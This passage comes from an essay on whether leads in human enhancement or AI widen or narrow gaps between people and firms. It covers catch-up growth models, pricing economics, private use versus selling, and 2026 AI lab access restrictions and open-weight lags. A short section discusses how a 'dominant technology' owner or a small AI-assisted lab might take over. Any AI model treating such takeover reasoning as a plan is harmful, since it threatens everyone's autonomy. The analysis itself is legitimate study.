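The follower's own discoveries contribute g_i, and c sets the speed of catching up. In the logistic version, the growth rate is

A_i'/A_i = g_i + c·(1 − A_i/A_m)

The two equations give nearly the same growth when the countries have similar productivity. When the follower is far behind, the last term becomes very large in the exponential version but never exceeds c in the logistic version. In the logistic version, the follower therefore cannot keep up if the growth from the leader's own discoveries exceeds the growth from the follower's by more than c a year. The table gives the long-run ratio of the leader's productivity to the follower's when the leader's discoveries add 3% a year and the follower's add 1%.

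| Catch-up speed, c | Exponential version | Logistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2.5% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1% | 3 | grows without limit |

The ratio can therefore grow without limit even if no player's growth feeds on itself. A modest, lasting advantage in discovery is enough if followers can absorb only so much each year. In the example from Sandberg's model, the leader's own growth is five percentage points faster than the follower's, so the limit of 5.2 would also disappear if sharing could never add more than, say, three points to the follower's growth.

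Benhabib and Spiegel tested which version fits better, using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and used years of schooling to measure ability to learn. Their equation combines the two versions through an adjustable number s, which is 1 for the logistic version and −1 for the exponential one. Their main estimate of s was 2.3, which was statistically compatible with 1 and significantly above zero at the 10% level.

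They then estimated that, to catch up with the United States, the leader in their sample, a country had needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling among people over 25 in 1960. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Of all 84 countries, 49 grew faster than the United States.

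This is good evidence that countries can fall behind for decades while useful knowledge is available elsewhere, but weaker evidence for an exact threshold. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same growth figures they compared it with, so the match is not a successful forecast, and they say it is not a formal test. Other versions of their calculation put the 1960 threshold between 1.29 and 2.75 years of schooling. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, their estimate of s was close to 1, but they could no longer rule out zero.

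The threshold also rises as the leader becomes better educated, because the leader then makes discoveries faster and followers need more schooling to keep up. By 1995 the estimate had risen to 1.95 years, but schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. If people resemble countries in this way, enhancing the ablest could push others below the threshold without any change in them. Basic education or a simple enhancement could bring them back above it, even if they remained far less able than the leaders.

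### Gaps that feed each other

A single equation can also leave out a way for the gap to grow. People may differ in both ability and wealth, and each difference can add to the other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this kind of process in two rival economies with advanced AI. The leader has better AI and uses it more widely. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides data and experience that improve the AI.

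Suppose each of these two gaps would shrink by 10% a year on its own, because the follower copies the leader, but each also adds 15% of its size to the other every year. If the two gaps start out equal, both grow by 5% a year despite this diffusion. Because Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms of ratios, a leader who starts 1.2 times ahead is about 9 times ahead after 50 years.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions because nobody knows how strong these effects really are. Some ended in convergence because copying or slow investment wore down the early lead. In others, the feedback passed a critical strength and a modest lead became extreme dominance. This could happen without self-improving AI, and even when no single feedback was strong enough to cause it alone. The main model assumes that AI can completely replace human labour, so its results describe a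 possible future economy.

The reinvestment loop works the same way when ability and money are separate quantities. An enhanced person's lead in ability might fade as others learn their methods, but the money they earned from it could pay for the next enhancement before the lead disappears. Whether published knowledge keeps the ratio bounded then depends on how quickly the knowledge spreads, how quickly ability produces wealth, and how quickly wealth can be used to increase ability.

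### Slower growth and a technological ceiling

In most of the examples so far, the absolute gap has grown without limit because the leader's level has grown exponentially. The gap can settle at a fixed size if the leader gains the same amount each period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing advanced AI this way. The leader advances at speed ν, the follower advances at speed a through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. The gap then settles at (ν − a)/δ.

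Gan set δ at 10.6% a month to match a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader who stopped. At that rate, if the leader gains 5 points a month and the follower's own research adds 1, the gap settles at about 38 points. Because the gap then stays constant while both levels rise, the ratio between them falls towards 1.

Sandberg's formula for a technological ceiling, in which growth falls in proportion to 1/(1 + Y_n), also leaves the absolute gap at a fixed size if people share nothing. But he let l fall in the same way as k, and with free sharing the gap begins to shrink, as he expected. If k and l start at k0 and l0, every difference shrinks once the total of all levels exceeds k0/l0. With the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.01, that total is 5. Two players at 10 and 1 start above it, so the gap between them narrows from the beginning, but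 extremely slowly. Once growth becomes linear, the time since the start has to increase about elevenfold for the gap to halve.

A real ceiling, at which growth stops, would have a stronger effect. In his later review, Sandberg described it with the logistic equation

X' = r·(K − X)·X

where K is the most that anyone can ever know and r, here, is a growth constant. Growth is nearly exponential at first and stops as X approaches K. Suppose K is 100, two people start at 10 and 1, and r is 0.0005, so that growth far below the ceiling is about 5% a period. Even if they share nothing, both eventually reach 100 and both gaps disappear. But the absolute gap first rises from 9 to about 54, after 68 periods, when the leader is near the top and the follower has only begun to grow quickly. It does not fall below 5 until about period 149.

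Once the leader reaches the ceiling and can no longer move away, sharing would help the follower close the remaining gap. In the Nelson and Phelps model, the gap g/Φ(h) falls to zero when g is zero, even for people with little education, as long as they learn at all. In Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic version, every follower can also catch up once the leader stops, if c is above zero. But the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, which is why Gan's follower needs twelve months to make up a six-month lead.

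Nobody knows how high such a ceiling might be. Sandberg thought there might be only a finite number of useful facts to discover about nature, each harder to find than the last. Physics also limits how much information an object can store, but he put the limit for a one-kilogram system a metre in size at around 10^43 bits, far too high to limit anyone's lead soon. A particular enhancement could stop improving much earlier. Once a memory pill works as well as it ever will, early users have no better version to buy, and anyone who can afford the pill can catch up with them.

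## Why would sellers make enhancement cheap?

A ceiling on quality helps latecomers only if they can afford the product, and Witham expected ordinary commerce to lower the price enough. He wrote in his reply to Sandberg that "design effort is paid for by sales," and he thought this would also apply to improving human minds.

Customers ultimately pay the wages of the engineers who design better implants. Billions of people with modest incomes hold most of the world's spending money and, in Witham's words, "remain richer in total than any individual". Companies will therefore put most of their design work into products these people can afford. Anyone who gets ahead early has to buy from the same market, where the cheap products have received the most design work.

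Suppose two billion people each spend $100 a year on thinking aids, and the makers spend a tenth of that, $20 billion a year, on new designs. Somebody with a fortune of $1 billion could match that design spending for about 18 days. She might commission a few extra features, but she would probably do better to buy what everybody else buys. Her money then adds little to her lead, which weakens the reinvestment loop at the step where money buys more ability.

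Witham took the personal computer as his model, and he also expected trade to narrow the gap somewhat. He thought leaders had a selfish reason to help the rest of the world catch up, because it would speed up their own growth. Cleverer customers earn more and can pay for more design work, and the leaders can buy the results too.

### A billion-dollar design

Suppose a company spends $1 billion designing a thinking aid, and each copy then costs $100 to make. The company could sell it to 1,000 rich people at $2 million each, taking in $2 billion and making a profit of about $1 billion. Or it could sell to 100 million people at $500 each. It would then make $400 on each copy, or $40 billion in total, and keep $39 billion after paying for the design.

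At $500, the company needs only five million of the 100 million customers to earn as much as it would from the 1,000 rich ones. If more than five million bought, it would prefer the lower price. The luxury market would be as profitable as the full mass market only if each rich buyer paid about $40 million.

The cost of a copy makes a big difference, as the table shows.

| Customers | Profit if a copy costs $100 | Profit if a copy costs $1,000 |
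|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at $2 million | about $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| 100 million at $500 | $39 billion | loss of $51 billion |

If a copy costs $1,000 to produce and most people can pay no more than $500, the mass market disappears, while the luxury business hardly changes. With these numbers, the mass market is more profitable than the luxury market as long as a copy costs less than about $480 to produce.

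A high design cost does not have this effect, because the company pays it whichever customers it chooses. A high design cost can even give the company a reason to sell to the mass market. If the design cost $10 billion, the company would lose $8 billion by selling only to the rich, but could still make $30 billion from everyone else.

### The transhumanists' official answer

In the summer of 1998, transhumanists were drafting the Transhumanist FAQ for newcomers. One question was whether new technologies would benefit only the rich and powerful. An early answer, in a compilation that William John posted on 21 July, was that cars, radios and telephones had all been luxuries until mass production and competition lowered their prices. The answer also claimed that innovations always benefit the whole of society, which a few successful products cannot establish.

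Four days later, Bostrom (1998) posted a more careful draft, which said that new technologies typically start out expensive and get cheaper. Usually only research subjects and the very rich can get an experimental medical procedure, but its cost falls as it becomes routine. By 1998, many people in rich countries had access to laser surgery for tumours and to PET scanners, and even very poor people had benefited from vaccines. However, governments and charities paid for much of that vaccination, so it is weak evidence that sellers will reach the poor by themselves.

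Bostrom thought the greatest advantage might go to people with the resources, knowledge and willingness to learn new tools, and that individuals or countries that resisted change would be left behind. He thought society would still have to decide how much wealth to redistribute, though there would be much more of it. In a revision she posted the same day, Aegis (1998) suggested that such people would have the greatest advantage "in the beginning". She also mentioned the freenet movement, which was working to bring internet access to communities that could not afford it.

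Peter McCluskey, another list member, found Bostrom's draft too abstract. On 5 August he proposed asking the doubters why greedy capitalists would prefer to invest in products that only the rich would buy, and how many investors had got rich on mass-market goods compared with Rolls-Royces, yachts and caviar. He named Intel, AOL, Coke, Exxon and Disney as companies that priced their products for tens or hundreds of millions of customers.

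This is a good point about incentives, but some companies still make products only for the rich, such as yachts. In the pricing example, a company with no chance in the mass market could still make $1 billion from 1,000 rich customers. Bernard Arnault, whose company LVMH sells luxuries such as handbags and champagne, has at times topped lists of the world's richest people. So McCluskey's question gives us a reason to expect cheap enhancements, but not to expect that the rich will have nothing better.

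### Rivals and the inventor's share

Sandberg (1998) made the fullest case for falling prices on 27 August, in *Hollywood Economics (was Sentism)*. He complained that list members were reasoning about the future as if it were a film. In these films, a lone genius invents something that nobody can reproduce without his secret notebooks. A company then sells it to the ultra-rich and illegally crushes any competition.

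Sandberg wrote that real engineers work in large teams that exchange information, leak quite a bit of it, and often replicate each other's work by accident. New inventions are usually gradual improvements, and the first prototype of a real breakthrough is usually no better than the technology people already use. Someone who builds a new device has a monopoly only until somebody else brings out another version. He admitted that he did not know the theory of monopolies well, and that patents can delay competitors, as he thought Xerox's had for a while.

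Without competition, a company could keep charging $500 for an enhancement that costs $100 to make. Suppose four other companies each spend $1 billion designing their own version, and the five share the 100 million customers equally. Each sells 20 million copies and needs to earn $50 per copy above the production cost to recover its design costs, so competition can push the price down to about $150. More rivals would not necessarily lower the price further, because with ten companies, each would have only 10 million customers and would need to charge at least $200.

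At $150, each customer who would have paid $500 keeps $350 of the benefit, and the companies only just cover their costs. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that innovators in the American economy keep only a minuscule fraction of what their innovations are worth to society. In a 2004 version, he estimated their share at about 2.2%. They captured about 7% of the benefit at first, and these profits then eroded by about 20% a year.

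So people who invent and sell enhancements will probably pass on most of the benefit. They may still get very rich, since 2.2% of a trillion dollars is $22 billion. The estimate also measures only how innovators share the benefit with everybody else, not how rich and poor customers divide the rest. And an average over past innovations is a poor guide to an innovation whose owner refuses to sell it, as den Otter expected would happen with superhuman intelligence.

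### Premium versions and early access

A company could sell a premium version to the 1,000 rich customers at $2 million and a basic version to everybody else at $500. If both cost $100 to make and share one design, it would earn about $41 billion, instead of $39 billion from charging everybody the same price. But the rich can buy the basic version too, so the company has to make the premium one much better, perhaps by leaving useful features out of the basic one.

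In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a debate Hanson organised, Sandberg played down the difference between premium and basic versions, using mobile phones as his example. Swedes still called the phone by its 1980s nickname, the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 so many of them had one that it no longer showed status, though snobs could always buy an exclusive model. However, an exclusive phone makes much the same calls as a cheap one, while a premium enhancement might let its owner think much better than the basic version would.

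The company could also sell one version and cut the price over time, charging $2 million at first and $500 a few years later. Sandberg expected something like this for life extension. He thought the rich and the adventurous would use a therapy first, but demand would be so great that many people would work to lower its cost, and competitors would look for their own versions. Most people would eventually get it, and in the long run, he said, it "doesn't matter" that early users might have had it a few years sooner.

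That is reasonable for a therapy that works equally well whenever a person starts it, provided they live long enough to get it. A delay of a few years matters more when an enhancement helps its users earn the money for the next one. After a three-year delay, early users earn 1.33 times as much as later users if incomes grow by 10% a year, but 3.4 times as much if they grow by 50%. Falling prices therefore keep this ratio small only if products spread quickly compared with how fast the early users improve. Sandberg similarly wrote in September that one has to compare how fast technologies spread with how fast new ones appear.

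### How Sandberg's emphasis changed

In February Sandberg had included the spread of technology among the equalising forces and doubted that they would be enough. On 30 April a newcomer to the list asked who would get transhuman technologies first, and whether this would lead to a class struggle. Sandberg replied that the technologies would probably spread as the telephone had, from experimenters to the rich and then to almost everyone. He asked whether fast growth might still create an ever-widening gulf, but wrote that the spread of technology was speeding up too, so there would most likely be no "real gulf" unless other factors created one.

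Nine days later, on 9 May, Sandberg described a different obstacle, which even free tools would not remove. He suggested that the software and tools for amplifying intelligence would be freely available, but that most people would fail to see the point or would wring their hands instead of using them. People would select themselves by whether they adopted the new tools and could use them, with no board choosing who could take part.

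The post on Hollywood economics relied almost entirely on falling prices and competition. The next day, Sandberg wrote more cautiously that it was "by no means clear" that differences in wealth would disappear, even with advanced nanotechnology and AI. Everyone might be equally rich in matter and energy, while true genius and wisdom stayed rare and expensive. He also thought it did not really matter if one person had a higher score than another, as long as both were well off and could keep improving.

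In the September debate, Sandberg took a position between those of February and August. He repeated that a technology few people could afford would be less profitable than a mass-market one, but accepted that a technology which gives its few users an advantage makes them more likely to get the next one early. He concluded that intelligence amplification would greatly speed up growth, but that it was not obvious whether it would make people more different or more alike. Two years later, he still called growing differences an objection to the Singularity "well worth considering".

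The February and April forecasts are hard to reconcile, but much of the rest is compatible. His equations dealt with how much people differ, while the August post was mainly about whether most people would get the technology at all. Everyone can end up with a mobile phone, for example, while the gap between their incomes keeps growing.

### Silk stockings and scouts

Economists had made versions of Witham's argument long before. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that Queen Elizabeth I already owned silk stockings, and that capitalism's typical achievement was to bring them "within the reach of factory girls" for less and less work. He thought Louis XIV would have been delighted with modern dentistry, but that electric light was no great benefit to someone who could afford plenty of candles and servants to tend them.

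Schumpeter thought mass production had narrowed the real gap between rich and poor, even though their shares of money income had barely changed for a century. Factories mostly lower the prices of things ordinary people buy, while the rich spend more of their income on personal services and handmade goods, whose prices depend largely on wages.

Suppose one person earns 100 and another earns 10, and the price of factory goods halves. The poorer person spends 80% of their income on these goods, so their usual shopping now costs 40% less. The richer person spends only 20% on them, so theirs costs 10% less. Their incomes now buy what about 16.7 and 111 would have bought at the old prices. The ratio has fallen from 10 to 6.7, although the absolute gap has grown from 90 to about 94.

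Schumpeter's mechanism would work for an enhancement that can be made in a factory or downloaded, but much less well for one that consists mainly of a skilled person's time, such as private coaching.

Hayek (1960), in *The Common Sense of Progress*, gave the rich a more active role. In his view, they pay for experiments with ways of living that will eventually be available to many. In the pricing example, the first 1,000 customers can pay for the whole design before anyone has made a cheap version. Investors confident of a mass market could also have paid for it, so rich customers are most useful when nobody yet knows whether a product is any good.

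Hayek believed the same forces could widen the gap at first and narrow it later. Once poorer people's position starts to improve quickly, businesses can gain more by serving the masses than by catering to the rich. He thought American experience supported this, though the excerpt gives no figures.

He also saw no reason to call anybody too far ahead as long as people occupied all the steps between the top and the bottom, but he allowed that large gaps between steps might be a reason. Such gaps matter a great deal for enhancement because a manufacturer may only be able to cut its costs gradually, from $2 million to $100,000, then to $10,000 and then to $500. New customers at each price pay for the work needed to reach the next. If nobody has an income between those of the very rich and the very poor, the first price cut brings in hardly any new customers, and the company has little reason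 to make it.

### When cheap copies are not enough

Some enhancements may never be cheap to copy. Sandberg made an exception for any method that depends on something "intrinsically expensive", although he thought this rather unlikely for life extension. Hayek likewise accepted that personal services could never become available to everyone. If a surgeon needs a whole day to put in an implant, a larger market for implants does not make the operation faster. It may raise surgeons' fees until more people train as surgeons or somebody builds a machine that can operate.

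The supply may also be fixed. Suppose an implant needs a rare material, and there is only enough for 10,000 people. If the 10,000 keenest customers would each pay at least $300,000, sellers can charge about that much even if an implant costs $100 to make. Extra demand then raises the price but not the number of implants. Early users who have become richer can also outbid others for the next model, so in this case the market strengthens the reinvestment loop. High prices normally encourage people to find more of a material or a substitute, so the problem lasts only for things that nobody can produce more of. That may be true of the genius and wisdom that Sandberg had in mind.

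Witham's argument also fails for an enhancement whose only benefit is to put its user ahead of others. Suppose 200 equally good applicants want 100 university places, each worth $40,000 to them, and a company sells a pill that lets anyone who takes it beat anyone who does not. If the company sells 100 pills, the buyers are sure of a place and nobody else has a chance, so each buyer would pay up to $40,000, or $4 million in total. If it sells a pill to all 200 applicants, each has an even chance with the pill and no chance without it, so each would pay up to $20,000, which is again $4 million in total. The company would have to make 100 more pills for no extra revenue. If it did sell to everyone, the applicants would have spent $4 million to end up with the same chances as before.

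Few enhancements are likely to help people only by putting them ahead of others, because someone who thinks more clearly can usually get more done whatever other people take. But the more of the benefit comes from beating others, the less a seller gains from reaching everyone.

### Who has the buying power?

Witham assumed that most of the world's buying power would stay with ordinary people, which is part of what he needed to show. He compared the billions of buyers with one individual, but the enhanced might be a large group. A company choosing its customers would consider how much they can spend in total.

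Suppose 8 billion people have an income of 1 each, while 1,000 enhanced people have 10,000 each. The 8 billion then have 800 times the total income of the enhanced. That multiple stays the same if the ratio between an enhanced person's income and an ordinary person's stays at 10,000. If the ratio rises by 10% a year, the total income of the enhanced exceeds everybody else's after about 70 years. So Witham's argument is circular if he meant it as proof that the ratio has a limit. It relies on a large mass market to keep enhancement cheap, and on cheap enhancement to help ordinary people keep enough income to support that market. If the incomes of the enhanced grow fast enough relative to everybody else's, the same reasoning implies that sellers will design for the enhanced instead.

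Witham's argument is still strong for the early years, because the mass market starts out much larger and, in this example, sellers have decades to spread enhancements before that changes. Ordinary people also don't need to hold most of the world's money to be worth serving. If 100 million of them can each pay $500 for something that costs $100 to make, a company can earn $40 billion from them after production costs, however rich anyone else becomes.

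The rich may compete with ordinary customers for the same engineers, factories and materials. If the rich bid up the cost of a copy from $100 to $1,000, sellers will stop serving ordinary customers, even though those customers have as much money as before.

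## When does it pay to keep an enhancement instead of selling it?

The owner of an enhancement may earn more by using it privately than by selling it, in which case nobody else can buy it. Witham, by contrast, assumed that whoever designs an enhancement will want customers for it.

Suppose an owner earns U₁ a year from using an enhancement that nobody else has, and U₂ a year from using it once customers have it too. Selling it also brings in a profit of S. The owner does better to keep it private if

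U₁ > U₂ + S

The difference between U₁ and U₂ is what the owner loses because sales strengthen its rivals. An investment firm with a pill that helps its traders predict prices might earn $3 billion a year from it while no one else has it, but only $0.5 billion if other traders took it too. If selling the pill would bring in $1 billion, the firm should keep it. The maker of the $500 thinking aid can earn $40 billion from 100 million customers after production costs. To earn as much from private use, a staff of 10,000 would have to produce an extra $4 million per employee. If the maker doesn't compete with its customers, U₂ is about as large as U₁, so any profit from sales is a gain.

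Owners have the most reason to keep an enhancement that is valuable mainly for beating other people, and the least reason to keep one that is broadly useful, because no single organisation has enough staff, land and machines to use it everywhere. They can also compromise by selling a weaker version, refusing to sell to competitors, or renting out the enhancement without revealing its design.

Den Otter expected U₁ to be larger than anything customers could pay for godlike intelligence. Whether it is depends on how long the owner can stay the only one who has it and how much the owner can do alone.

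### Races to be first

Private leads may also be less profitable than they look, because people compete to get them. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, pointed out that hardly anybody owns a long-term right to carry out a particular project. Microsoft's dominance in operating systems gave it many attractive investments that nobody else could make. But companies had raced for that position, and raced harder because they could see how valuable it would be.

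Suppose an implant costs $1 billion to develop. A company that starts now will get back $1.05 billion after a year, while one that waits three years for better tools would get back $1.5 billion. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, a company that waits for the larger return will lose the project to one that starts now. Hanson concluded that projects begin about as soon as they offer the market rate of return, and that the race to start first eliminates most of the return above that rate.

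This argument is about average returns, which don't measure the gap between the winner and everyone else. If ten companies each spend $1 billion on an equal chance of a $10.5 billion prize, their average return is 5%, but one company gains $9.5 billion and the other nine each lose $1 billion. The argument also applies only to opportunities that investors anticipate. Someone who discovers a valuable enhancement by chance can keep the whole surplus until others find out.

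Even a lucky person who discovers a thinking aid and keeps it private will soon run short of things that other people own. Hanson described these bottlenecks: most production needs land, energy, materials, specialised workers and official approval, so a large improvement in one of them typically adds only a little to output. He thought even nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of the price consumers pay is for transporting the electricity.

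### Does a private lead harm everybody else?

Hanson defined an investment's "internality", i, as the share of its total return that goes to the investor. If a project returns 10% in total and i is 0.5, the investor gets 5% and other people get 5%, perhaps by copying the idea. If i is 1.5, the investor gets 15% and other people lose 5%, perhaps because the investor takes their customers. Keeping an enhancement private usually raises i, since nobody else can copy it.

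In Hanson's model, very fast growth is possible only if i, the ratio of the investor's return (r) to the total return (A), is low enough. When growth (g) is very fast, it is roughly s·A, where s is the share of capital used to make more capital. People who expect to be much richer soon will not save unless the return is high, so r is roughly a·g, where a measures how much they dislike risk. Since r = i·A, it follows that i ≈ a·s. Because s cannot be more than 1, i has to be below a, which Hanson put at about 1. Explosive growth therefore requires investments that benefit non-investors on average.

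This is only a little comfort to people who fear being left behind by a Singularity, because a single owner can still profit at other people's expense even when the average investment helps them. Hanson also had no measurement of i, so he assumed 50% "somewhat arbitrarily" and said that ignorance about it was a cause for concern. Nordhaus later estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, which suggests that i is far below 1 for innovation in general.

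### Technologies that would give their owner control

Some list members feared a technology so powerful that its first owner could dominate everybody else. In the September 1998 debate, Sandberg called these "dominant technologies" and set four requirements:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anybody from developing a similar or competing technology.
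- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it for dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet these requirements. The United States could not control their development worldwide, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test. Sandberg added that nuclear weapons had produced no imbalance of power. That claim is too strong, since a country with the bomb can threaten one without it, but no nuclear power came to control all the other countries.

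Sandberg expected superintelligent AI and nanotechnology to turn out similarly, because competing groups would already have done research and built prototypes. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field. As knowledge grows, projects need more kinds of specialist, and a group that hires them is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. AI that can do the specialists' work weakens this argument, because a laboratory can then acquire the expertise without hiring more people.

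A year later, Yudkowsky also doubted that a small laboratory could take over suddenly, unless AI could already do much of the design. He thought a takeover would require at least a small country or a major corporation. But he believed even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could get past their security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the difficulty. Neither offered evidence, but both thought an owner would need a large organisation as well as an invention.

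### Secret jumps and openness

In his February 1998 post, Sandberg argued that the danger also depends on how evenly ability is spread. If there are players at every level, the strongest has to deal with some equals and with many weaker players who could ally against it. They would also watch closely for any attempt to pull away.

Sandberg was more worried about jumps planned in secret, because one player might become dominant before the others could react. Whether such jumps are possible depends partly on physics, partly on how good espionage becomes, and partly on whether the leading players demand openness from each other. Sandberg 
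thought they should use this "weapon of openness", as he called it, since nobody wants to be at the mercy of a rival and everybody gains from cooperation.

An owner can be open in this way without giving the enhancement away. A company can let inspectors measure what its product does without showing them how to build it. Rivals then know how far behind they are, but still have to work out how to catch up.

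### The limit that imitation sets

The imitation lag is the time between a leader's first use of a technology and its use by followers. If the frontier grows at a continuous rate g and followers always reach each level L years later, the follower's level today is what the leader's was L years ago. The leader has grown by a factor of e^(gL) since then, so the ratio between them is

ratio = e^(gL)

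| Growth of the frontier per year | Lag | Ratio | Absolute gap as a share of the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 years | 1.35 | 26% |
| 100% | 6 months | 1.65 | 39% |
| 100% | 10 years | about 22,000 | almost 100% |

A ten-year lag is tolerable when the economy grows by 3% a year but catastrophic when it grows by 100%. To keep the ratio between leaders and followers at 1.35 when growth rises to 100%, followers would have to cut their lag from ten years to about three and a half months.

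The ratio stays constant only if the growth rate g multiplied by the lag L stays constant. Even then, the absolute gap grows at rate g. If g is 100% a year and the lag lengthens by a month every year, the ratio also rises by about 9% a year. If a leader keeps its best work secret, the lag starts on the day the leader first used that work. For example, if the company had already used its products internally for six months before selling them, followers who trail the products on sale by four months trail the leader by ten.

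### Stronger models inside the laboratories

AI companies have models that are better than the ones they sell. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026.

A company can sell a model and still use it for its own research, but serving customers takes up chips its researchers could use. This competition for chips is increasing, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But sales also pay for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

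Competition gives companies another reason to sell. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a general index of AI ability, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. This looks like Sandberg's continuum of players, at least among models the public can see. If one of these companies stopped selling its best model, many of its customers could switch to a rival that is almost as good.

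The research value of private models is becoming large, though. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

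In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal models make it untenable to claim that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders who look only at public models can still make that claim.

Anthropic was only partly open about its lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Accelerating them would be the loss from U₁ to U₂, which the company avoided by keeping the knowledge private while still selling models. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so competitors and governments learned that research had sped up, but not how.

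Even this much openness depends on the company's consent. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic has, for the first time, left Britain's AI Security Institute out of testing before a release.

### Models for approved customers

Anthropic sells some abilities only to organisations it has approved. It distributed Claude Mythos Preview on a very limited basis in early April 2026, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a public release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with new safeguards, alongside the restricted Mythos 5.

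Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access because of national security risks. The government partly reversed the order later that month, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic has since restored public access to Fable. A government can therefore keep an enhancement off the market even when its owner wants to sell it.

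The current versions came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which they use for cybersecurity or biomedical research. If Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, an older model usually answers it.

Anthropic's stated reason is the danger of misuse. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could use the model to carry out far-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that the skills needed to find and fix a software weakness also help an attacker exploit it. The company therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models and lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

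The prices fit this explanation. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. A company that restricted a product to charge a rich few more would have set a higher price. But safety may not be the only motive. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 may pass requests about distillation (training one model on another's answers) to an older model. That restriction would protect Anthropic from imitators.

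Approval makes little difference to most work. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Approval matters far more in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), some of the organisations with early access reported finding at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Everybody who uses the repaired software benefits, so i can be below 1 even though few organisations have the model.

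### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anthropic's restrictions work only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. Anyone with the hardware can run open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters. The time these models take to match the best closed ones is a fairly direct measure of the imitation lag in AI.

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

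The lag shows no clear lasting trend. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Later releases were 130, 95 and 64 days behind, with Ergo at 175. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The absolute gap on its index grew from about 7 points to 8.

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected that the shrinking lag on one index would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's measurement on 3 December shows that Dborin was right to doubt it.

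Some tests show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained on some of the public questions, so the shorter figure could understate the lag. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British institute put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months and found it shrinking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it near the top of that range. Ordinary buyers can therefore expect to get the abilities that Anthropic restricts, but later than they get most other abilities.

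The lag on public general tests has stayed between about two and six months since 2024. Epoch AI's figures suggest it lengthened slightly between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, but Raschka's show no steady trend.

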